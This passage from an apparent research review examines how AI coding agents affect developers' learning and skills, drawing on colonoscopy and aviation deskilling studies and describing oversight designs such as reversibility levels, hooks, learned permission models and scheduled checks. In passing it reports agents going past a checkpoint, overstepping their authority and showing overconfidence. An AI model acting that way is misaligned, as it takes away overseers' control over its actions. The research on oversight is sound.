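| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

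The groups are too small to show that a developer can avoid the loss by asking for explanations, and the score of 86% comes from two people. Anthropic accepts that the comparison doesn't establish a causal link.

Self-selection is a more serious problem. Developers were randomly assigned to work with or without AI, so the two groups should have been similar at the start. But those with AI chose how to use it, and the ones who asked for explanations may have differed from the others in skill, interest or patience.

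Suppose that, of 100 developers, half would score 80 on a quiz and half would score 50, regardless of how they used AI. If 40 of the stronger developers and 10 of the weaker ones ask the AI for explanations, those who ask will average 74 and the rest 56. Asking appears to raise scores by 18 points, even though it has no effect on anyone's score.

How developers use the AI may also be a result of struggling rather than a cause. The four developers who kept asking the AI to fix errors took the longest and scored the lowest on the quiz. Perhaps relying on the AI kept them from learning. Or perhaps they found Trio confusing from the start, which would explain both their repeated requests for help and their low scores.

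Liu and colleagues' second experiment shows how misleading it can be to compare people by how they chose to use AI. People who mostly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints. The two groups had done about equally well on a pretest. However, the 37 people who had access to the AI but said they never used it solved 89%, while the control group, which had no access, solved 77%. Both groups worked without AI, so using it can't explain the 12-point gap. The people who declined the help were probably more able or more motivated, and the pretest's three easy fraction problems were too few to reveal it. Similar pretest scores therefore may not rule out a difference in ability between the people who asked for answers and those who asked for hints.

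Balepur and colleagues' data show a similar difference. Students who accepted the agent's edits one file at a time scored 78% on the questions about their code, while those who let edits through automatically scored 62%. But the first group had also scored higher on the background quiz, 71% to 60%, and the groups had only seven and six students, respectively.

The patterns also depend on how researchers define them. In July, Contractor and Reyes classed 32% of the students who used AI as having it do the work for them. In the October version, which has a separate category for mixed use, the figure is 9%, or about seven people. In both versions, students who used AI mainly for explanations kept their gains a week later, while those who had it write for them lost the advantage in their essays. This is consistent with explanations being helpful, but about seven students are too few to conclude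 much about those who delegated.

Fan sorts this research by what the researchers assigned at random. Most of the experiments assigned access to AI, so they show the effect of having access. Three assigned the kind of help the AI gave, so they show the effect of that design. None assigned how much of the thinking people did themselves, which is hard to assign because a person can read a hint passively or check a complete answer carefully. Fan concludes that who does the thinking is a strong candidate explanation for the results, but not an established one.

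Researchers can reduce self-selection by randomly making a certain use of AI easier or harder. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a study that did this with logic puzzles by varying the cost of asking for help. People who had asked for help solved 3.42 items per minute when they later worked alone, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. This comparison is still subject to self-selection because people chose whether to ask. Comparing everyone who faced a high cost with everyone who faced a low one would avoid that.

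Another approach is to compare types of problem instead of types of people. Fan cites a study of 3.2 million interactions on an online learning platform. After ChatGPT was released, students spent less time on problems that AI could solve easily. Their scores fell on supervised tests of what they remembered but rose on unsupervised ones. This is some of the best evidence that the effect extends beyond the laboratory, although other aspects of students' work may have changed at the same time.

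Records of programming practice also suggest that the effect varies between people. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest site, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, except among those who had qualified for elite contests. The records alone don't show whether the best programmers use AI in a way that helps them learn, or whether they improve quickly whatever they use.

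### From answering to starting the work

In all the main experiments described here, the assistant helped only when the person asked. Even Balepur and colleagues' agent edited files only after a student had typed a prompt. Any claim about an assistant that also decides which work to start is therefore an inference from these results.

Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to reduce learning more than their chat assistant did, and so does Anthropic, but neither tested an agent. Shen and Tamkin suggest that writing a request can itself be useful practice. Some developers in their study spent several minutes on a single question, rereading the instructions and rewording what they wanted to know. An agent that starts a repair unasked removes that step. It may also fix errors before the developer sees them, and Shen and Tamkin think the people who worked without AI learned much of what they did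 from errors. Balepur and colleagues did test an agent and found a large loss of understanding, but they measured a different outcome from Shen and Tamkin and used a different comparison group.

An assistant that takes initiative could also help people learn, because beginners often don't know what to ask and it could offer an explanation at the right moment. In a semester-long trial that Fan describes, students who received specific instructions on what to improve had about three times the odds of revising their work, compared with students who received only questions to reflect on. Novices don't always do better when left to work things out. The effect on learning would depend largely on whether the assistant explained a failing test or repaired it.

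The closest thing to a direct test comes from chess. Contractor and Reyes mention a 12-week training programme in which one version of an AI gave students tips automatically at key moments, while the other also let them ask for help whenever they liked. Both versions gave unrequested tips, so the experiment tests the effect of letting students ask more freely and can't isolate the effect of unrequested help.

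Chen and colleagues compared ordinary chat assistants with proactive ones that took more initiative in programming. They looked at the tests that students' programs passed and at the students' preferences, but neither shows whether the students could have written the next program alone.

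## Do experienced people lose skill and judgement, and does it matter?

Most people in those experiments were learning something new. The risk for experienced developers is deskilling, which psychologists studied in factories and cockpits decades before coding agents existed.

### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described industrial plants where a computer runs the process and a human operator takes over when something goes wrong. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator the rest. The operator gets the cases that were too hard to automate, and loses the routine work that would have been practice for them. The argument has four steps:

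1. Skills fade without use. A practised operator moves the process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice makes it swing around the target. After years of only watching, the practised operator may control it like a novice.
2. Operators take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual at that moment.
3. They also lack a current picture of the process. People who controlled a plant by hand might arrive up to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what it was doing.
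4. Watching doesn't fill the gap, because people can't stay alert for more than about half an hour to something that hardly changes. And the company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, who now has to judge whether it is doing the job correctly.

A developer who mostly delegates is in a similar position. *Agents That Teach* (2026) describes how developers, before agents, learned as they solved problems by searching for answers, reading explanations, weighing alternative fixes and writing one they could justify. An agent now does all of that for ordinary faults. The developer is left with the faults the agent has failed to repair, in code it may have changed dozens of times since the developer last read it. Fixing those faults requires practice at tracing faults, an up-to-date picture of the code and a sense of when the agent's explanation is wrong, all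 of which developers used to get from the repairs they now delegate.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to time pressure. Bainbridge thought that people could be impressive problem solvers when nobody was rushing them, but struggled when time was short. A developer can usually spend an afternoon reading the code, or restore the previous day's version while they think. They can also ask the agent to explain its work, though its explanation may repeat its mistake. The argument therefore applies best to outages and security breaches, and less well to a difficult bug that can wait a few days.

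### Doctors on the days without AI

The best-known study of deskilling by AI comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) followed 19 doctors at four Polish clinics. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel), and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. The system was on only some days, so the researchers could compare how often doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after.

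| Examinations | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex barely changed the result.

But this is a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed besides the AI. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the clinics took more patients from the waiting list. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that busier doctors may have had less time or been more tired. Osmani also doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a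 skill in three months. The fall was largest at the two clinics with the highest starting rates, possibly just because those clinics had had an unusually good few months beforehand.

The last row of the table is another reason for doubt. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas no more often than they had without it a few months earlier. The AI may have made them less attentive even while they were using it. Or the patients or working conditions may have changed in a way that affected every examination, with or without the AI, in which case the AI doesn't explain the whole drop.

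*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a later trial in Norway, found no lasting loss of skill. Thirteen doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, over 5,013 examinations. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, but after adjustment there was no clear change from their starting rate when they stopped using it. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a three-year study of 53 doctors in which those with high detection rates kept improving at examinations without AI, though ordinary experience gained over that time could have hidden a loss.

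The Norwegian paper, which shares an author, Yuichi Mori, with the Polish one, suggests a way to reconcile their results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A doctor who is used to seeing a box appear around each growth may search less carefully on a day without the boxes, then return to old habits once the AI is permanently removed. If so, the Polish study measured attention more than ability. The Norwegian experts may also have lost less when they stopped using the AI, since it had never raised their detection rate and they may have largely ignored it.

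In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed "skill reallocation" as another explanation. Doctors who trust the AI to spot growths may put their effort into exposing the whole surface of the bowel and deciding what to do about what they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed the same in Poland, which is consistent with this explanation, but these growths were too rare for the study to settle the question. Budzyń and two coauthors replied that they had meant to generate a hypothesis, not to prove one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

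### Pilots and manual flying

Aviation has had automation for much longer. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), researchers asked 126 randomly selected airline pilots to fly a landing approach by hand, using only basic instrument readings. Long-haul pilots, who make few flights a month and use automation intensively, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did. Airlines didn't assign pilots to routes at random, and long-haul pilots also make fewer landings, so the result is evidence about lack of practice more than about automation itself. Still, the study measured a difference among a fairly large number of professionals, and it shows that thousands of hours of flying experience don't make up for a lack of recent practice.

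Skills don't all fade at the same rate. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact, even among those who rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that are normally automated, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position, working out the next navigation step and recognising that an instrument had failed. When they navigated without the flight computer, which none of them practised, they missed five of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of 4,686 feet.

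Casner and colleagues also interrupted the pilots about every two minutes to ask what they were thinking about. Pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, compared with 7% when they flew entirely by hand. Those whose thoughts wandered more under automation did worse on the thinking tasks. They may have lost those skills because they had stopped following what the automation was doing, but the researchers tested each pilot only once, so they couldn't measure how much any of them had lost.

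### Developers report more than anyone has measured

The evidence on working developers is thinner. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed the same 95 professional engineers in October 2024 and April 2025. Most said they were spending less time on most development tasks, and 82% said they spent less time writing code. Their work shifted from creating code towards checking it, and they described doing more "supervisory" work (directing the AI, evaluating its output and correcting it). So the engineers were practising different things, which is one condition for deskilling. But the data on time use are self-reported, and both surveys predate today's coding agents. Vella and Blincoe also asked about skills but don't report the answers in this paper.

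In the essay *Stack Underflow* (2026), Malouf, a software engineer at a large technology company, describes taking a programming test out of curiosity after more than ten years of coding. Malouf could explain the solution and even teach it, but gave up trying to write it. This is stronger evidence than a general feeling of decline because Malouf attempted an actual task. However, it is only one person's experience, and there is no score from before agents to compare it with.

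Widespread worry is even weaker evidence, because it doesn't show whether the fear is justified. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of American health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. People can also overestimate their own skill. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study in which 30 airline pilots believed their instrument flying was still very good, then flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. Performance on all five was below the standard for an American airline pilot's certificate.

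The closest parallel in office work may be a group of accountants in a 2018 study that Lenharo describes. They had used the same automated system, which wasn't AI, for more than a decade. When it was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. They had relied on it completely, while most developers have used capable agents for a year or two and still read some of the code.

### Which abilities are at stake?

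Four abilities matter here, and the evidence on them differs.

Writing code is the skill that developers most obviously stop practising, and Malouf's failed test is an example of what can follow. Pilots' hand skills held up well, but programming is closer to the thinking skills that faded. In an article by the news service Inside Science, Casner compares the hand skills to riding a bike. However, someone who has forgotten how to write a data structure in Java can look it up in minutes, so losing the syntax matters less than losing the ability to recognise a bad design.

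Developers may stay good at reading code, or even get better at it, because supervising an agent is mostly reading. This depends on whether they read what they approve, and many don't.

Noticing that something is wrong is probably the most vulnerable skill. The Polish doctors did it less often, and Casner's pilots struggled with it when the researchers secretly disabled the warnings for failed instruments. People also find it hard to tell that they are losing this skill, because someone who misses a fault usually doesn't find out at the time.

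To judge what to delegate, developers need to know where the agent tends to fail. They learn this from the failures they catch, so a developer who catches fewer will also learn less about what not to delegate. None of the studies above measured this judgement directly.

### Does expertise still improve the results?

Lost expertise would matter less if agents worked equally well for everyone. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated how expert the user seemed at that task on a five-level scale. A session counted as a verified success if Claude judged that the user had achieved their goal and there was firm evidence, such as passing tests.

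| | Sessions rated novice | Sessions rated intermediate or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Abandoned after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

These figures compare sessions matched on kind of work, estimated value, subject, month and the user's broad type of occupation. Most of the difference is between novices and everyone else. If we take the figures at face value, a developer who slipped from expert to intermediate would succeed only slightly less often, while one who slipped to novice would succeed about half as often.

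Expertise here means a good grasp of the problem, not skill at coding. In Anthropic's example, an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they know exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must follow and catch the case it gets wrong. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. An agent may therefore make up for lost coding skill much better than for a poor grasp of the problem.

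However, the ratings and outcomes aren't independent, because Claude judged both from the same transcript. It rated users as more expert if they told it what to verify, and a passing test then counted as evidence of success. A user may also look like a novice because the session went badly and Claude kept correcting them. Anthropic couldn't check whether the code still worked a month later, when a developer who understood it might have had the greatest advantage. Anthropic also sells Claude Code, so it has a commercial interest in finding that people in any occupation can succeed with it. Finally, the study compares different people, so it can't show what happens when one person's expertise declines.

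### The case for letting the skill go

A society can reasonably accept worse unaided performance in exchange for better performance with a tool. Programmers once wrote instructions for each processor by hand. Compilers took over that work, and few people regard the loss of the skill as a disaster. Calculators similarly took over long division. Van de Sande and colleagues mention calculators and autopilots as tools that people came to trust while some of their skills shifted elsewhere. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, accepts that continuous use of automation doesn't maintain pilots' manual skills, but it also credits automation with substantially improving flight safety overall.

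Developers also have to correct agents' work less often than they used to. By METR's measure, agents can now complete some tasks that would take a person more than a working day. In Anthropic's data, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in seven months. On this view, developers have little reason to practise debugging by hand, because they will soon no longer need to do it.

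A compiler translates an exact instruction by fixed rules, so its users rarely have to inspect the result, whereas an agent has to interpret a request that may be vague or mistaken. Losing some skill to AI is worthwhile only if the person and the AI together produce a better result than the person did before. Allan Tucker, another expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, put one side of the argument about the Polish doctors as "who cares if more cancer is identified". In that study the doctors found more adenomas with AI than on the days without it, but no more than they had found before they started using it.

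Whether delegating is worth the loss of skill depends partly on how much harm a slow repair does. Suppose, to invent an example, that an agent saves a developer five hours a week, or 240 hours in a working year. Once a year it can't repair an urgent fault, which a practised developer would fix in four hours and a rusty one in 20. If the only harm is the 16 extra hours of work, delegating is clearly worth it. But if the fault closes an online shop, and each hour of closure costs as much as 20 hours of the developer's time, the 16 extra hours of closure cost as much as 320 hours of that time, and delegating is a mistake.

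Suppose the agent improves and such a fault occurs only once in five years. If the developer still needs 20 hours to repair it, the average time lost falls to 64 hours a year, and delegating is worth it again. But if five years without practice have raised the repair time to 80 hours, the average is 304 hours a year and delegating isn't worth it. Bainbridge similarly argued that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have to step in.

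### Four replies, and how well they will last

Some people object that overseers need the skill, because their checks become less useful as they make more errors. Better agents weaken part of this objection, since tests and other agents can take over much of the search for ordinary bugs. Bainbridge already thought a person couldn't check a computer's decisions one by one as it made them, and could only judge at a higher level whether they were acceptable. That judgement will remain necessary however well agents write code, and it requires knowing what the software is for and what harm it could do. An agent's ability also doesn't guarantee that it will stay within its authority. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, agents overstepped about as often when they completed the task as they did overall.

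Another reply concerns people at the start of their careers. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of programming by prompting AI, warns that organisations that stop hiring junior developers now will have no senior ones in five to ten years. It cites a programming school that closed in 2024, whose co-founder blamed AI's effect on entry-level jobs. Bainbridge had a similar worry that plant operators who had learned by manual control would be replaced by people who never had that experience. This reply is weaker if agents take over senior work as well. But companies have to decide whom to hire before they know whether that will happen, and if they guess wrong, they can't train a senior developer in a few months.

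Tools also fail. In 2009 the automatic system on Air France flight 447 handed control to the crew after detecting faulty airspeed readings, and the aircraft stalled and crashed into the Atlantic. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* presents the crash as a case of degraded skill, but the passage it quotes from the accident report concerns a lack of training in manual flying at high altitude, so the crew may never have been taught the skill. As agents improve, they will fail less often, but people will be less prepared for each failure, as in the example of the shop. A company could also lose access to a working agent because the supplier raises its price, suffers an outage or loses permission to operate in a country. None of these becomes less likely as agents get better at writing code, but a second supplier would protect the company from most of them more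 cheaply than keeping every developer in practice.

Finally, many people value the craft. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators switching the process to manual. The operators may have done this partly because they were bored and partly because skill gave them confidence and standing among their colleagues. The engineers Vella and Blincoe studied mostly felt more productive with AI, but their experience of the work got worse, especially their ability to concentrate without interruption. Better agents don't weaken this reply, and may strengthen it by taking over more of the work that people enjoy. But an employer has little reason to pay for slower work just because developers enjoy it more, unless they would otherwise leave.

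## What lets an assistant take initiative while people keep control and skill?

Employers are more likely to accept slower work if it prevents mistakes. Several research groups have built the kind of support for overseers that Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi called for. Some designs add a check before a risky action, and others make people think before they see the AI's answer. Most of the designs for programming have had small tests, and some have had no users.

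### What supervising an agent involves

Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers work with coding agents on their own projects, then asked them to draw how they supervised. The drawings led to a framework with seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, giving the agent corrections, fixing things by hand, and updating assets the agent will use next time, such as instruction files. Waiting is a separate stage because many developers leave a running agent alone, and one watched YouTube. Permission prompts cover only a small part of this supervision.

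Park and colleagues then used the framework to analyse 102 Reddit discussions. Many developers put most of their effort into the plan so they would have less to watch and correct later. One recommended writing down what counts as finished before the agent starts, such as "done = this test passes and nothing outside file X changes". Others replaced written guidance with hooks, small programs that run automatically at set moments. A hook still works when an agent overlooks an instruction, as Weber's assistant did when it went past its checkpoint.

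Plans and hooks suit an agent that works overnight, because people set them up before it acts. But Park and colleagues chose the discussions with the most information about supervision, and they didn't measure whether any of these practices reduce mistakes.

### Actions that someone can undo

An agent can take more initiative with reversible actions because a wrong guess does less harm. Suppose a wanted action is worth 10, and an unwanted one does harm of 2 if someone undoes it and 200 if nobody does. For an agent that can't ask, Horvitz's threshold for the probability that the action is wanted is 17% if someone will undo every mistake and 95% if nobody can.

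The threshold also depends on how likely someone is to notice the mistake in time. If that chance is 90%, the average harm is 21.8 and the threshold is 69%. People can't reverse a fault they don't notice, and participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment left most silent defects unfixed.

Even a visible mistake can be harder to undo than it looks. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for restoring the earlier state exactly: someone saved that state in full, the agent can restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. They sort actions into five levels, from reading a file to disclosing something to outsiders, and their software asks for approval for actions at the third level or above.

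Their experiments show that an undo can erase other people's work. Restoring a saved copy of a file erased what a colleague had written since the copy was made. Deleting a database table that the agent had created made the database look just as it had before, but also erased a row that someone had added in the meantime. Merging the old and new text saved the colleague's work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but left a conflict for someone to resolve when they overlapped.

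People also disagree about what counts as reversible. With AI assistance, Sufi approved reversibility ratings for 148 tools, and only 75 matched the draft ratings. Sufi rated 67 of the other 73 as harder to undo than the drafts had. The system also didn't reduce interruptions. When Waghmare and Sufi applied it to 1,209 recorded runs without attacks, it would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a rule of asking before any change. The recordings came from general tests of AI agents, and the system might do better in programming, where developers already save old versions of their code.

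According to *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), as a general rule, the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it needs beforehand. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for a computer security agent, applies this rule strictly. The agent may take only reversible steps on its own, such as isolating a suspicious email, and must attach a reversal script to every action it proposes. However, according to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), rollback is the rarest capability among agents that run continuously, partly because it depends on what the agent recorded when it acted.

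### Firm limits and learned preferences

Developers often don't know how much they want an agent to ask until they have worked with it for a while. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) describe a coding agent that learns this from developers' responses. They first surveyed 21 software engineers who used coding agents. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and 12 worried about no longer understanding their own code.

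Hedwig separates firm limits from preferences. If a developer forbids changes to a certain folder, the software around the language model blocks them, whatever the model decides. A preference, such as reusing existing code where possible, goes into the model's instructions when it is relevant. This addresses both agents that ignore rules and fixed settings that make agents ask too much about some tasks and too little about others.

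Hedwig uses a separate statistical model to score each proposed action on 13 features, including the size of the change and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. In Shukla and colleagues' demonstration, Hedwig silently carried out actions that scored above 0.90. It also carried out those that scored between 0.20 and 0.90, but listed them for the developer to inspect afterwards. It asked first only about actions that scored below 0.20. Acting without asking in the middle range is safe only if the developer can still undo the action after reading about it, and Hedwig doesn't yet take reversibility into account.

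Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on only two invented developers, one cautious and one permissive. Over 11 edits, it asked the cautious developer six questions and the permissive one four. An AI judge rated four of the questions to the cautious developer as necessary, and none of those to the permissive one. Claude Code, given the cautious developer's rules in an instruction file, asked about only two of the four edits that needed approval, but it never interrupted the permissive developer. Each system had one run, and only Hedwig had past decisions to learn from.

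Hedwig's learning is worrying in two ways. If a developer approves by reflex, Hedwig learns to ask less often, although it also tracks how carefully the developer reviews changes. In a separate exercise with three simulated developers, it learned in all three cases to give more weight to the agent's stated confidence, but Kaddour and colleagues found some agents badly overconfident.

### When to ask during a long job

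An agent that checks with the user only at the end of a long job may have built many steps on an early mistake. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of being right, the whole job will be right only 35% of the time. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people deal with such mistakes. The participants usually looked at the final result, searched the steps from the beginning for the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest.

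Zhou and colleagues built a model that chooses when an agent should ask the user to check its work, to minimise the expected time spent confirming results, finding errors and redoing work. It calculates this time for each possible gap between checks, then works backwards from the last step to find the best set of checks. The agent interrupts the user less often when it is more reliable or when checks take longer.

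In a test with 48 people and a simulated agent, intermediate checks reduced the average time per task by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds. They saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and almost none when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Most participants (81%) preferred them to a single check at the end. Many thought a shopping task was too trivial to need several checks, yet the checks shortened that task by 17%, the largest percentage reduction among the three kinds of task.

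The saving would probably be smaller in everyday use, because every trial in the comparison contained an error. Under Zhou and colleagues' settings, about a third of such jobs would have no errors, and extra checks on those would only add time. The model also measures only time, so a deleted file counts the same as any other step to redo. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems.

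### Seeing what a change affects

A list of edited lines doesn't show a reviewer what else depends on them. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) adds a map of the project beside the chat with the agent. The map shows up to about eight parts of the program, labelled by what they do, with arrows for how they work together. Parts blink while the agent works on them and stay highlighted after it changes them. A developer who saw an arrow from a shared date function to refunds might think to test refunds.

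Sixteen developers, half of them with the map, used an agent to make three successive changes to an existing program. Both groups completed every task and understood the features they built about equally well, with median scores of 6.0 out of 16 with the map and 5.5 without it. Those with the map earned more of their points for knowing how parts were related (37 of 44, compared with 27 of 44 for the others) and fewer for knowing where the code was. They also kept a steady pace on the later tasks, while the others slowed by a median of 4.5 minutes.

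With eight people in each group, most of these differences could be due to chance. One AI model graded the answers and another drew the map. If the map is missing an arrow, it could give a reviewer false confidence. Developers with the map trusted the agent slightly less, which may be a good sign. The map made relationships easier to see, but all eight developers who had it admitted accepting at least some changes without really checking them, and they sent 43 of their 47 requests through the ordinary chat.

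### Thinking before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing functions are designed to interrupt quick decisions so that people examine an AI's advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three kinds in an experiment with 199 people. Participants saw pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong a quarter of the time. Some people had to answer before seeing the advice, some had to click to see it, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it.

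| Help | Found the right ingredient, all questions | Found it when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI advice with an explanation | 56% | 8% |
| The same advice with cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

Forcing recovered a little under half of what people lost by following bad advice. It barely changed the overall result, which suggests that people also followed good advice slightly less often. People found the forcing versions more complex. Those who liked and trusted their version more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. For the complete answer, which included choosing a replacement, forcing clearly helped only people who enjoy demanding thinking.

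A later experiment with 214 people, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), applied the idea to AI plans for writing tasks. A prompt about the plan's assumptions reduced overreliance the most without adding mental effort, but users thought a "what if" prompt was more helpful, so a company that relied on user ratings would choose the less effective prompt.

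*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) tested an "explanation gate" in an experiment with 78 novice programmers. Some worked without AI, some used it freely, and some had to explain the AI's code in their own words before they could add it to their project. A second AI model scored each explanation and asked guiding questions until the explanation was good enough. The two groups with AI produced equally good programs. Everyone then had 30 minutes to do maintenance work without AI, and 77% of those who had used AI freely failed, compared with 39% of those who had had to explain the code.

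Participants here didn't choose whether to explain the code, so self-selection is a less likely reason for the gap than in Shen and Tamkin's study, where participants chose the patterns of use that seemed to preserve learning. But the maintenance test came in the same two-hour session, so the study doesn't establish how long the benefit lasts. Experienced developers might also resent a gate that appears whenever the AI adds two lines of code.

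The gate requires an explanation after the code appears. Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*, also tried asking for one beforehand. They compared seven techniques on 82 novices, then tested improved versions of the best two on 42. In the most successful technique, the learner says what each step should do before the AI reveals the code for it. This gave learners a more accurate idea of what they could write without AI, without increasing their mental load. People who overestimate their ability may also overestimate how well they can check work they delegate to an agent.

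A gentler option is to let developers decide when to learn. *Agents That Teach* proposes SHIELD, which follows a coding agent's reasoning and queues questions about unfamiliar ideas. If the developer's answer reveals a gap, SHIELD prepares a short lesson and tests them again later. The queue avoids interrupting developers, but a busy one can ignore it indefinitely. SHIELD's designers at the consulting firm Accenture haven't yet tested it in a user study.

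### Working without the agent

Forcing keeps people thinking about the agent's work but doesn't give them practice at doing the whole job. *Agents That Teach* notes that researchers in aviation and medicine have proposed a minimum amount of unaided practice. One developer in Park and colleagues' Reddit sample does something similar by periodically rewriting "one risky function or migration without the agent".

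That is one person's habit, and none of the studies described here tested scheduled practice on developers. The best argument for it comes indirectly from airline pilots, whose recent practice predicted their manual flying better than their total experience did. Tracing a fault is probably a better exercise than typing routine code, which an agent can easily supply. Choosing the tasks at random, as Huang and Vishnoi recommend, would also show whether developers' unaided performance is declining.

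### An outdated package at two in the morning

Suppose the online shop's code relies on an outside package, called a dependency, to calculate dates. One night a coding agent notices that a newer version of the package fixes a security flaw. The new version also counts days differently, and the shop uses the package to decide whether customers can still get refunds. There is no sign that anyone is exploiting the flaw.

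On its own, the agent reads the release notes, finds every place where the shop uses the package, and tests the new version in a separate copy of the project. Deleting the copy undoes any changes. The copy should have no passwords or customer data, because installing a package can run someone else's code. The agent doesn't message anyone, because the news can wait until morning.

The assistant drafts a pull request with the new version, the changes needed to use it, and instructions for restoring the old one. It doesn't merge the pull request, because once the change is live, the shop may wrongly refuse a refund, and restoring the old code won't bring back a customer who has given up.

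When the developer starts work, the agent asks whether the refund period should end at midnight in the customer's time zone or the shop's. This is a business decision that the existing tests can't settle. The agent asks before showing its draft so that its guess doesn't influence the developer's answer.

The log records the old version, the state of the code when the agent started, the evidence the agent relied on and the tests it ran. It also records the agent's decision not to wake anyone, so the team can later judge whether that was right. The agent can add to the log but can't edit earlier entries.

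Before opening the draft, the developer writes a test by hand for a refund on the last permitted day. The test could reveal a fault that the existing tests miss. Writing it also makes the developer work out how dates affect refunds, which they would need to know in an emergency, whereas changing the version number by hand would teach them almost nothing.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the developer spends five minutes on the question, 15 on the test and 10 reviewing the draft. That is 30 minutes, compared with 90 for the whole update by hand. The shop has 40 updates a year, ten of which affect important code. The developer does one of those ten entirely by hand for practice. The 30 routine updates each take two minutes to approve or 20 to do by hand.

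| Arrangement | Developer's time per year |
|---|---|
| Approves all 40 updates in two minutes each | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| Follows the steps above for important updates and approves the rest quickly | 7 hours |
| Does everything by hand | 25 hours |

The middle arrangement keeps about three-quarters of the time that quick approval would save. It takes 5 hours 40 minutes more than quick approval, so it is worthwhile if it prevents one mistake a year that would take six hours to fix. This depends on sorting the updates correctly. A firm rule, such as treating anything the payment code uses as important, is safer than relying on the agent's confidence.

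**If the developer is a novice,** the agent should hold back its draft for longer. It could point to the release notes and ask what might break, then reveal its solution one step at a time. The novice would explain the finished change before proposing it, and a senior colleague would still need to approve it, because a good explanation doesn't prove that the code is safe. This might take the novice two hours and the colleague 20 minutes. The colleague could have finished sooner working with the agent, so the team should count the extra time as training.

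**If the update changes the production database,** which holds the shop's live orders, the agent should not have permission to alter that database. It can draft the update and a recovery plan, and test the update on a copy filled with made-up orders. A person then decides when to run the update, preferably at a quiet hour with a colleague available.

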